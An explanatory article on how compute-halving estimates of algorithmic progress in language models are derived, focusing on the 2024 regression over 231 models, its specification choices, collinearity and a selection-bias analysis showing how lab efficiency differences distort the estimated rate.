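# How the choice of models biases regression estimates of algorithmic progress in language models

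## What a compute-halving time measures

Algorithmic progress in language models is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers can improve one by using more computation in training, or by getting more from the same computation with better network designs, training procedures and data. Researchers usually state the gain from better methods and data as an annual factor, so 3× a year means that the same performance takes a third of the computation one year later. They also state it as a compute-halving time, which is the time it takes for the required computation to halve.

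*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3× to 60× a year. The difference matters to anyone who forecasts or regulates AI. The training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5× a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so efficiency gains would contribute less to progress than compute growth at 3× a year and far more at 60×. The rate also matters to governments that watch for dangerous models by the size of the training run, because a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in about 25 months at 3× a year, and in under seven months at 60×. Some of the gap between estimates exists because researchers set out to measure different things, and much of the rest depends on which models they put in the sample.

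### Training compute and performance

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines as a count over the whole run, not a rate per second. Developers often don't publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network and tokens are the word fragments it reads. The estimate for a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

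Performance has no such natural unit, but one common measure is loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Its loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the network's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

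OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare their models this way. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds that different datasets and tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens) give different losses, which makes comparisons between laboratories unreliable. He also noticed that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though a change of tokeniser may distort that comparison. Most of the company's gains in that period came from later training, so judging it by loss alone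 would have suggested little progress.

Benchmark scores do reflect later training. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Because scores have a floor set by guessing on multiple-choice tests and a ceiling of 100%, equal gains in ability do not produce equal gains in score. Some researchers therefore use the logit, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Others combine many benchmarks into an index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test.

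A scaling law links performance to compute. If a developer trains a series of models with the same methods and increasing compute, performance, measured on a suitable scale, rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The compute slope is the gradient of that line, or the rise in performance from, for example, a tenfold increase in compute.

### A shift of the curve to the left

When a better method arrives, the whole curve moves left, because each level of performance now takes less compute. The width of the shift is the efficiency gain. The same move also lifts the curve, since a fixed budget now buys more performance. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the leftward shift an access effect, because more organisations can afford a given level, and the upward shift a performance effect. (Their horizontal axis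 shows dollars, which brings in the price of chips. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because hardware got cheaper. A compute-halving time leaves hardware prices out.)

Researchers also multiply a model's actual training compute by the efficiency gain since some reference date and call the product effective compute. If a training run uses 10²⁵ FLOP and its methods are four times as efficient as those of the reference date, its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

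Researchers cannot measure the shift directly, so they take the total rise in performance, subtract the part that extra compute should explain, and credit the remainder to algorithms and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this remainder to the Solow residual, the growth in output that growth in capital and labour does not explain. The remainder also includes errors, such as those from a wrong compute figure or an inflated score.

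An annual factor *F* equals log₁₀*F* orders of magnitude a year, and the halving time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log *F*.

| Annual factor | Orders of magnitude a year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.30 | 12 months |
| 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
| 6× | 0.78 | 4.6 months |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months |
| 16× | 1.20 | 3.0 months |
| 20× | 1.30 | 2.8 months |
| 60× | 1.78 | 2.0 months |

Some papers use the natural logarithm of *F* instead, which is easy to mistake for a factor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a halving time of 8.4 months as a rate of 0.99 per year, which corresponds to a factor of 2.7 per year.

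### Four invented models

Suppose that performance follows a simple equation:

score = constant + *k* × log₁₀(compute) + *g* × years

Here *k* is the compute slope, and *g*, the time coefficient, is the number of points that better methods add each year at fixed compute. A developer who only wants to maintain the same score can therefore cut log₁₀(compute) by *g*/*k* each year, which reduces the compute required by a factor of 10 to the power *g*/*k*.

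The next example has two frontier models, which are among the most capable when released, and two followers, which match an earlier model's capability with less compute.

| Model | Year of release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier A | 0 | 10²⁴ | 40 |
| Follower A | 2 | 10²³ | 40 |
| Frontier B | 2 | 10²⁵ | 80 |
| Follower B | 4 | 10²⁴ | 80 |

Follower A and Frontier B came out in the same year and differ by a factor of 100 in compute and 40 points in score, so *k* is 20 points per tenfold increase in compute. Frontier A and Follower B used the same compute four years apart and differ by 40 points, so *g* is 10 points a year. The ratio *g*/*k* is 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, which is 3.2× a year or a halving time of 7.2 months. A direct comparison gives the same rate, since each follower matched its predecessor's score two years later with a tenth of the compute.

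Changing one model's score changes the estimated rate. If Follower A had an unusually skilled team and scored 50, a regression on the four models would give *k* = 15 and leave *g* at 10. The estimated rate would rise to 4.6× a year, although the field had advanced no faster. If instead Follower B had scored 70, *g* would drop to 7.5 and the rate to 2.4×. Because the rate depends exponentially on *g*/*k*, a modest error in points can cause a large error in the annual factor.

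Leaving out the followers makes the problem worse. Between Frontier A and Frontier B, the score rose 40 points in two years while compute grew tenfold, which implies only that *k* + 2*g* = 40. The values *k* = 20 and *g* = 10 satisfy this equation, but so do *k* = 30 and *g* = 5, which give 1.5× a year, and *k* = 10 and *g* = 15, which give 32× a year. Compute and calendar time rise together at the frontier, so a sample of frontier models alone can hardly separate their effects. The estimate depends heavily on the followers because they make it possible to choose between these values.

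Estimated compute slopes have wide margins of error. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens et al., 2026) reports a slope of 0.642, with a standard error of 0.252, in one check on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. If an estimate of 3× a year were based on that slope, and the time coefficient stayed the same, a slope one standard error lower would raise the estimate to 6×, and a slope one standard error higher would lower it to 2.2×.

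### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to reach a capability after some model has first reached it. Anyone with release dates, scores and compute estimates can observe it, as with Follower A, which used a tenth of the compute. Frontier progress is the gain in the best attainable performance at a given compute budget that comes from better methods. Measuring it in the example would require knowing what score the developer of Frontier A could have achieved with 10²⁵ FLOP in year 0, but nobody trained that model. The equation can estimate that score, at 60 points, only because it assumes the same compute slope at every date. This estimate would attribute 20 of Frontier B's 80 points to better methods.

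Anson Ho describes the same difficulty with real models in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for the research group Epoch AI. Researchers cannot tell from records of past models what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques available at the time. They can train models with old techniques to find out, but the public experiments have used many orders of magnitude less compute than the largest training runs.

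The catch-up rate and the frontier rate can differ. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the clearest example. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets followers match its result with less compute, but, as Ho's Epoch AI essay notes, it doesn't give anyone a more capable model for the same 10²⁵ FLOP. It therefore speeds up catch-up without advancing the frontier. A method that helps only in very large runs that followers cannot afford can have the opposite effect. The catch-up rate is relevant to a government worried about how soon a dangerous capability will spread to smaller developers, while the frontier rate matters for forecasting the next leading model.

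OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Larger training runs and better methods both lower loss, and loss figures alone cannot separate their effects, so the acceleration cannot be converted into a compute-halving time.

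### The published estimates

Ho's Epoch AI essay includes a table of estimates, mostly for pretraining. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a regression to about 200 models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) tracked the model trained with the least compute at each score. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated the compute slope from families of models that share a training method, and also tried two alternatives.

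In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated algorithmic progress from the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, using a slope from two model families. Their estimate is 3× a year in Ho's table and about 3.5× in their own text.

| Source | Estimate a year | Halving time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 7.6 months | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
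| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 7.6 months | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6× | 4.6 months | 2× to 50× (95%, across model families) |
| The same, direct observation | 10× | 3.6 months | 2× to 400× (spread of results) |
| The same, ordinary regression | 20× | 2.8 months | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Scher, median | 16× | 3.0 months | none given |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20× | 2.8 months | 2× to 200× (80%) |
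| Ho's Epoch AI essay, best guess | 10× | 3.6 months | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Every range in the table includes 7× to 40× a year, so the estimates are imprecise but do not strictly contradict one another. Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, which cover only chance variation within a sample and under a model, so a badly chosen sample can put the true value outside them. The interval labels also need care, because the published version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a halving time of 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to 1.5× to 64× a year, but calls it a 90% interval.

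Ho lists figures for post-training (everything after pretraining) separately, and these have even less evidence behind them. Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated gains of 5× to 30× from individual innovations, and Ho and Berg (2025) credited early reasoning models with a gain of roughly 10× on some benchmarks. These are one-off gains, not annual rates. Anthropic's safety policy gives an annual rate of 3× but no reasoning for it.

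Headline figures can also agree by accident. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares three that seem to confirm one another independently: the 2024 regression's halving time of 8 months, a guess of 4× a year (6 months) by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3× a year (7½ months) that other researchers derived from falling prices. The third figure is about the cost of running models, not training them, and Byrnes disputes the other two for separate reasons.

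Ho guesses that progress is 10× a year, counting all training compute, including post-training. This is higher than the 3× he and his colleagues reported in 2024, and he is not confident in it. He argues that progress is fast because different approaches, and comparisons between individual models, all give rates of several times a year. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on the benchmark MMLU with the same training compute, and dividing that gain by the slope of score against compute among GPT models gives 2× to 5× a year. But he also notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so 10× a year implies about a millionfold gain in efficiency between them, and their designs do not look nearly that different.

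Two later estimates are much lower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, they found gains of 12× from data and 3.7× from models, which multiply to about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used records from a public contest in which entrants train a GPT-2-sized model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The result was 1.6× a year with the data unchanged and about 2.2× with an allowance for better data. Both estimates could miss much of the progress in large models, because neither includes post-training and a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses a ten-millionth of the compute of one of 10²⁶. But both compare training recipes under controlled conditions, whereas the regressions use models that differ in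 laboratory, budget and release date.

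## The regression on 231 language models

The eight-month halving time comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Scher, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, calls the canonical paper on the subject. Anson Ho and eight co-authors released it as a preprint in March 2024 and presented a revised version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December. They fitted one equation to the losses of language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured progress in pretraining only. The two versions have the same headline finding, but their data and other results differ. The figures below come from the preprint unless otherwise noted.

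### From coefficients to a halving time

Ho's team started from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, often known as the Chinchilla law:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training dataset. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. The team then let both errors shrink with the calendar:

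loss = *E* + *A* × exp(−*pt*)/*N*ᵅ + *B* × exp(−*qt*)/*D*ᵝ

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *p* and *q* are the rates at which better methods shrink the two errors. After one year, the data error on the same dataset is smaller by a factor of exp(*q*). A developer who only wants to match the old loss can instead cut the data by a factor of exp(*q*/β), because *D* has the exponent β. "Effective data" is therefore *D* × exp(*qt*/β). Similarly, effective parameters are *N* × exp(*pt*/α). The quotients *q*/β and *p*/α play the same role as *g*/*k* in the four-model example.

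Compute is roughly 6*ND*, so the two savings multiply and their growth rates add. The halving time for compute, in years, is

ln 2 ÷ (*p*/α + *q*/β)

If better methods halve the required parameters in time *T*ₙ and the required data in time *T*ᴅ, the halving time for compute is 1 ÷ (1/*T*ₙ + 1/*T*ᴅ).

The preprint's central coefficients are *p* = 0.004, α = 0.068, *q* = 0.036 and β = 0.040. With these values, parameter efficiency improves by a factor of only 1.06 a year, a halving time of nearly 12 years. Data efficiency improves 2.5× a year, which halves the data needed about every nine months. Multiplied together, the two give 2.6× a year, or a halving time of 8.7 months. The published figure of 8.4 months differs because it is the median from bootstrapping, in which Ho's team refitted the equation to 100 random resamples of the data. The team also calculated that better methods take 8.6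 months to lower the loss by as much as an optimally allocated doubling of compute would.

These coefficients are too uncertain to show that nearly all progress came from using data better. The 95% intervals for *p* (−0.058 to 0.032) and *q* (−0.002 to 0.080) both include zero. In resamples where one was high, the other tended to be low, so their combined effect is much better determined than either alone. Ho has since written, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes led it to assign most of the gain to parameters instead, while the overall rate for compute was much more stable.

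### From 410 models to 231

The sample began with 226 papers that reported a perplexity per token on at least one of three standard texts. Two of the texts, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set. The third, the Penn Treebank, is an older corpus of mostly newspaper text. Ho's team chose these texts because researchers had used them for many years, which makes old and new models comparable. The team also tested 25 models with a public evaluation program, bringing the total to about 410 models.

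The equation needs a loss, a publication date, a parameter count and a dataset size for each model. According to an appendix, 370 models had all four, but the regression used only 231. The main text gives missing information as the only reason for dropping models, but that can account for only about 40 of the roughly 180 dropped. Other filters presumably removed the rest. The team excluded distilled models, compressed or pruned models, models designed by automated search, models that retrieve documents while running, and cache models, which adapt to recently seen text, because they expected all of these to scale differently from ordinary models.

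The team also capped the sample at three models per paper. Variants from one paper share methods and errors, so including many of them makes an estimate look more certain than it is. The paper on Meta's OPT models had supplied 14. The cap removed about 50 more models according to the main text, but about 35 according to an appendix. If these came out of the 231, the main fit used only 180 to 196 models. As a check, the team kept all the models and estimated the correlation between those from the same paper. This gave a halving time of 8.1 months in the preprint, close to the main result, but 4.5 months in the NeurIPS version, where the capped sample gave 6.1.

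These rules favour models from researchers who published their sizes and still tested on WikiText or the Penn Treebank. They exclude commercial models with undisclosed sizes, such as GPT-4. They also exclude distilled models, so the sample lacks some of the most efficient followers. The remaining models are small by present standards. About 80% of those with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP.

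The selection also favoured successful models within papers. Where a paper presented ten or more models, Ho's team prioritised those with the lowest perplexity in their category, and they left out minor variations and ablations (runs that remove one component to measure its effect). If this preference was equally strong in every year, it would mostly cancel out of the trend, but the omitted ablations are the closest thing in this literature to a controlled comparison of methods.

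The sample contains 103 transformers and 127 other models. The transformer, introduced in 2017, processes the tokens of a passage in parallel, and nearly all current language models use it. Most of the others are recurrent networks, which read one token after another. More than half of the sampled models therefore use designs that leading developers have since abandoned. When Ho's team added a separate term for transformers to the equation, they estimated that the switch to transformers was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of average progress. The main equation spreads this gain evenly over the whole period.

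Losses from different papers are also not strictly comparable. The team estimated that a year of progress cuts perplexity by about 10%, and thought this too large for changes in testing to explain. But some of the complications they list involve single changes with larger effects. In one recurrent network, switching from whole words to word fragments cut perplexity by about 30%. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size cut WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. A one-time change of that size has a limited effect on a trend over eleven years, but it could dominate an estimate over two or three years.

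For the NeurIPS version, the team also checked which models had seen the benchmarks in training. About 85% had trained on a benchmark's training set but not its test set, about 2% on neither, and about 13% on the test set. Fitting the regression to the 85% alone gave 5.7 months, close to the 6.1 for the full sample, so the excluded models do not seem to drive the result.

### Ninety ways to fit the data

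Ho's team tried 15 forms of the equation, each with six strengths of regularisation (a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero), which makes 90 specifications. In some forms, the three benchmarks had separate rates of progress. In others, only parameters or only data became more efficient, and a few let the exponents α and β differ or change over time. The team compared the specifications by leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted each one to all models but one, predicted the loss of the model left out, and repeated this for every model.

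The preferred specification omits *E*, which could not be estimated precisely from the data, and lets *A* and *B* differ between benchmarks. It explained about 91% of the variation in the losses it was meant to predict. Its mean squared error was 0.0486, compared with 0.0485 for the best specification, and it had two fewer coefficients and a single rate of progress for all three benchmarks. It gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.4×). Including *E* gave a halving time of 8.8 months.

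Cross-validation shows that the date matters. Scaling laws with no algorithmic progress had errors of at least 0.063. Cross-validation is much worse at identifying the rate of progress, because specifications with almost equal errors implied very different rates. The ten best specifications had a pooled median doubling time of 7.8 months, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 256× to 1.6× a year.

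One alternative specification, which deserves more attention than it got, replaces parameters and data with total compute, much as the four-model example does. It gave halving times of one to five months. Ho's team rejected it for a good theoretical reason. A formula that includes only compute treats a network with one parameter and 10²⁴ training tokens as equal to one with 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens. Real models are less extreme, but their ratio of tokens to parameters still varied by more than five orders of magnitude. The preprint also gave a strong empirical reason to reject the specification, a prediction error of 0.72. In the NeurIPS version of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, that error is 0.055, against 0.047 for the preferred specification, although the text still describes the compute-only one as far worse than any other. The theoretical objection still holds, but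 the statistical case against the faster estimate is now much weaker.

The estimate also depends on how *D* is defined. The main fit uses the size of the dataset, however many times the model read it. Some papers reported 100 to 1,000 passes over the same text, and for those models 6*ND* is far below the number of operations performed. Counting every token seen, and assuming a single pass where the number was unknown, gave an estimate of 9.1 months, or 2.5× a year. Dropping the roughly 90 models with an unknown number of passes gave 3.5 months, or 11× a year, with the same equation and the same definition of data. The first interval (4.8 to 16.9 months) lies inside the second (1.4 to 20.9), so chance could explain the difference. In the revised data the order reverses, with 1.7 months when the team filled in the missing values and 3.0 when they dropped those models.

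The team tested for an acceleration by letting the rate of progress change once, at the start of a chosen year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff for every cutoff year, but the difference was large for 2017 and marginal for the others. They did not take this as strong evidence of a speed-up, but noted that the data could not rule out a smaller one.

They also ran the regression on the 127 non-transformers alone and found a halving time of 8.8 months, with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8. A negative halving time means that the compute needed for a given loss grew. A halving time near zero means extremely fast progress, while no progress corresponds to an infinite halving time, so an interval that runs through zero includes extremely fast rates and leaves out the slowest ones. The interval shows only that this half of the sample cannot determine even the direction of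 change, so the agreement between 8.8 and 8.4 months means very little.

Direct comparisons between models in the dataset gave a similar spread. Ho's team looked for later models that matched the perplexity of GPT-2, Gopher or Megatron-LM with less compute, and found halving times of 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months. They preferred the regression because few models were available for each comparison.

Extrapolating the rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×, but no comparison in the data shows even 10,000×. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues can account for less than 100× at small scale and attribute much of the rest to gains that grow with compute.

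### Five to 14 months, or two to 22

The preprint's abstract gives a 95% interval of around 5 to 14 months, and the NeurIPS abstract gives a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. The NeurIPS interval is wider despite its lower confidence level because it pools several specifications, while the preprint's interval is for the preferred specification only. An appendix to the NeurIPS version contains the figures needed to compare them properly.

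| Halving time in months | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred specification, 95% | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Preferred specification, 90% | not given | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Pooled specifications, 95% | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |
| Pooled specifications, 90% | not given | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |

The main text of the NeurIPS version calls 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval. That must be a mistake, since the abstract and one appendix call it a 90% interval, and another appendix gives a wider interval of 0.9 to 24.6 months beside the preprint's 95% intervals. Ho's later table of estimates appears to repeat the error, since it also labels the 1.7 to 22.5 range as 95%.

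The numbers changed because Ho's team rechecked the data, corrected mistakes, and pooled results differently. The preprint combined the ten best specifications, which could include the same form of the equation several times with different regularisation, while the revision took the best version of each form. The preferred specification involves no pooling, so its row shows the effect of the corrected data. The fast end of its 95% interval moved from 4.5 to 2.4 months, while the slow end moved only from 14.3 to 14.8. The "22" in the abstract therefore comes from differences between specifications.

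The headline figure stayed at "approximately every 8 months" after the revision, partly because it now refers to a different estimate. In the preprint, it was the preferred specification's 8.4 months. In the NeurIPS version, that specification gives 6.1 months, or 3.9× a year, and the eight months is the pooled median of 7.5 rounded up. The change is well within the original uncertainty, as the team pointed out, but quoting eight months as the preferred specification's result is now out of date.

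At the fast end, rounding 1.7 months to 2 also lowers the implied progress from 133× a year to 64×. Ho's team said there was reason to be sceptical of such fast rates and reported them for transparency.

The code also had an error, which Parker Whitfill found. Epoch AI says it "didn't change the numbers very much", but Ho does not describe the error there. He attributes the wider interval to updated data and says that the central estimate stayed the same. The table shows that the data explain only some of the widening, and that the central estimate is unchanged only in the rounded headline figure.

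### Compute and date rise together

Much of this instability comes from collinearity, the problem that the two frontier models illustrated in the four-model example. Epoch AI's summary of the paper lists it among the limitations. It affects the whole sample, not just the frontier, because compute budgets grew every year for almost everyone in the field. Few people trained a 2012 design with a 2023 budget, or tuned a modern design to do well with very little compute.

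If every developer's dataset had grown by a factor of e (about 2.7) each year, the data error would have shrunk each year by *q* from better methods and by β from more data. The regression could have estimated only the total of the two, which is 0.076 at the preprint's estimated values.

| *q* | β | Total | Halving time for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 16.0 months |
| 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.076 | 9.2 months |
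| 0.046 | 0.030 | 0.076 | 5.4 months |

The values in all three rows would give the same predicted loss for every model, and all of them lie within the preprint's 95% intervals. A regression that overestimates *q* also underestimates β, and both errors increase *q*/β.

Real datasets did not grow so evenly, and models that depart from the trend make it possible to separate the two effects, as the followers did in the four-model example. But the more closely the models follow the trend, the less precise the estimates are. If the date accounted for 90% of the variation in the logarithm of dataset size, the standard errors of *q* and β would be about three times as large as if the two were unrelated. Adding a few models with unusually large or small budgets for their year would reduce these errors much more than adding models that follow the trend, which would reduce them only slowly.

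Collinearity alone makes an estimate imprecise but does not bias it. It also makes the estimate depend on the models with unusual budgets, and the equation assumes that the developers of those models were as skilled as other developers at the same date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows that if skill and budget are correlated, the estimate is also biased.

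## How differences between laboratories bias the regression

In the four-model example, one follower with an unusually skilled team raised the estimated rate from 3.2× to 4.6× a year. Across 231 models, such errors mostly cancel out if a developer's skill is unrelated to its training budget. If the two are correlated, the errors add up, and a larger sample doesn't remove them. Parker Whitfill of MIT works out the direction and size of this error in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*.

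Whitfill points out that the equation in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, taken literally, rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI than a university group, in the same year. Anson Ho has since conceded in his Epoch AI essay that this assumption of equal efficiency is "clearly false".

### The hidden efficiency term

To keep the algebra short, Whitfill considers data alone, with a network so large that its size no longer matters and no irreducible loss. Each model then gets a hidden efficiency term, ε:

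loss = *B* × exp(−*qt*) ÷ (*D* × exp(ε))ᵝ

The other symbols mean the same as in the 2024 equation. The new term measures how far a model's efficiency lies above or below the trend for its date, on a logarithmic scale. A developer with ε = 0.69 gets as much from one token as a typical developer of the same date gets from two. The average of ε is zero, and ε has no trend over time, because any trend would be part of *q*. Taking logarithms gives

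ln loss = ln *B* − β ln *D* − *qt* − βε

Nobody has data on ε, so the regression leaves it out. This causes omitted-variable bias whenever ε is correlated with a variable in the regression.

Suppose a large and a small laboratory release models in the same year. The large one used ten times as much data, but the small one is twice as efficient, so their effective data differ only by a factor of five. The gap in log loss is then 70% of what a tenfold difference in data would cause with equal methods. A regression that uses only the dataset sizes therefore underestimates β by 30%. As a result, it attributes too little of the fall in loss to the growth of datasets over the years, so it also overestimates *q*, and both errors raise *q*/β.

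With enough models, the estimates settle at

estimated β = β × (1 + *c*/*V*)

estimated *q* = *q* − *s* × β × *c*/*V*

Here *c* is the covariance between ln *D* and ε, *V* is the variance of ln *D* around its time trend, and *s* is the yearly growth of ln *D*. The ratio *c*/*V* describes how efficiency varies with dataset size among models of the same date. If this ratio is −0.25, a developer with ten times the data is typically 1.8 times less efficient (10 to the power 0.25).

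Adding *s* times the first estimate to the second makes *c* disappear. The regression therefore gets the total yearly fall in loss right, and only divides it wrongly between data and methods. Writing *r* for the true rate *q*/β, this means

estimated *r* + *s* = (*r* + *s*) ÷ (1 + *c*/*V*)

Whitfill writes the bias in the equivalent form −(*r* + *s*) × *c*/(*V* + *c*) and states a theorem that if *s*, β and *q* are positive and *c* is greater than −*V*, the bias has the opposite sign to *c*. This means that when datasets grow, more data helps and methods improve, progress looks too fast if the developers with less data are more efficient, and too slow if they are less efficient.

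The condition on *c* excludes only extreme cases. It requires that developers with more data still have more effective data, even if they are less efficient. Beyond that limit, the estimated β would be negative, which would wrongly suggest that more data makes models worse.

Bootstrapping doesn't reveal this error, because every resample contains the same correlation.

### The sign of the correlation

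Whitfill expects developers to test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute to use, which could produce a positive or negative correlation between the quality of their methods and their compute.

Suppose Anthropic and xAI compete to release the best model, and Anthropic's methods are so much better that it can win with a modest dataset. If it cares only about having the leading model, it has no reason to use more data, so better methods are paired with less compute. Laboratories that follow the leaders by copying published techniques also combine high efficiency with low compute. Both cases make *c* negative and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress too high.

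On the other hand, the companies with the largest datasets may also have the best data engineering and the most know-how. In the forecasting model of Whitfill and colleagues, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the compute spent on experiments, which suggests a mechanism. If laboratories with large training runs also run the most experiments, and keep some of the results to themselves, they will have better methods.

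Small models can also be inefficient because nobody tries to make them efficient. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a discussion of an earlier regression on image classifiers, one commenter points out that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down. Researchers had little reason to optimise for small budgets, so the data would make compute look more important than it is. *c* would then be positive, and the regression would underestimate progress. The argument is weaker for recent language models, because several developers now work hard on small ones.

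The hidden term can also vary between models from the same laboratory. The regression in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* leaves a residual for each model after accounting for scale, date and developer, and a company could use its best recipe for its largest model or its smallest. The correlation between the hidden term and scale can therefore be positive in one sample and negative in another. The 2024 regression excluded distilled models and included many small academic ones, which makes a positive correlation more plausible there than in a recent sample full of small commercial models.

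### From 3× to 6.9× or 1.8×

The same algebra works with total training compute in place of data. Suppose true progress is 3× a year, so *r* = ln 3 = 1.099. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of notable models grew 4.1× a year, which gives *s* = ln 4.1 = 1.411. Let *V*, the variance of log compute around its trend, be 4. The standard deviation is then 2, so a typical model's compute is within a factor of about seven of the trend for its date.

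If the covariance is −1, then 1 + *c*/*V* is 0.75 and the estimated rate is 2.510 ÷ 0.75 − 1.411 = 1.935, or 6.9× a year. If the covariance is +1, then 1 + *c*/*V* is 1.25 and the estimated rate is 2.510 ÷ 1.25 − 1.411 = 0.597, or 1.8× a year.

| Covariance | Efficiency with ten times the compute, same date | Estimated rate a year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.2 times lower | 37× | 2.3 months |
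| −1 | 1.8 times lower | 6.9× | 4.3 months |
| 0 | the same | 3× (the true rate) | 7.6 months |
| +1 | 1.8 times higher | 1.8× | 13.9 months |
| +2 | 3.2 times higher | 1.3× | 32 months |

An efficiency gap of 1.8 times between developers whose budgets differ tenfold does not seem extreme, yet it is enough to more than double the estimated annual factor. The error is also lopsided. A negative covariance shrinks the divisor towards zero, so the estimate can grow without limit, while a positive one brings it down gradually. (It would take a covariance of about 3.1 to make progress of 3× a year look like none at all.)

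Errors in compute figures have the same effect as a negative covariance, even if all laboratories are equally good. A model looks inefficient for its budget if an outsider overestimates its compute, and efficient if the outsider underestimates it. Random errors in log compute therefore produce a covariance equal to minus their variance. In the example, errors with a standard deviation of 1, or a factor of 2.7 either way, would be enough to turn 3× into 6.9×. Many published compute figures are outsiders' estimates, which is a reason to suspect that regressions on compute overestimate the rate of progress, unless a positive correlation between budget and skill offsets the effect.

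### The simulation

Whitfill also tested the theorem on artificial data. He kept the real dataset sizes and publication dates from the 2024 sample but generated the losses from the simplified equation, with β = 0.37 and data efficiency improving at a continuous rate of 45% a year (1.57× a year), about half the rate Ho's team found for data. Each model had a random ε that was unrelated to its date but correlated with its dataset size. Whitfill varied this correlation between −1 and +1 and ran the ordinary regression on the artificial losses 1,000 times for each value.

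When the true rate was 45% a year, the regression estimated 16.5% with a correlation of +0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. The 93% is close to the 90% a year that the preprint's coefficients imply for data (0.036 ÷ 0.040). So a moderate negative correlation could produce the published figure for data even if the true rate were half as high. The simulation doesn't show that this happened, because Whitfill chose the correlation rather than measuring it.

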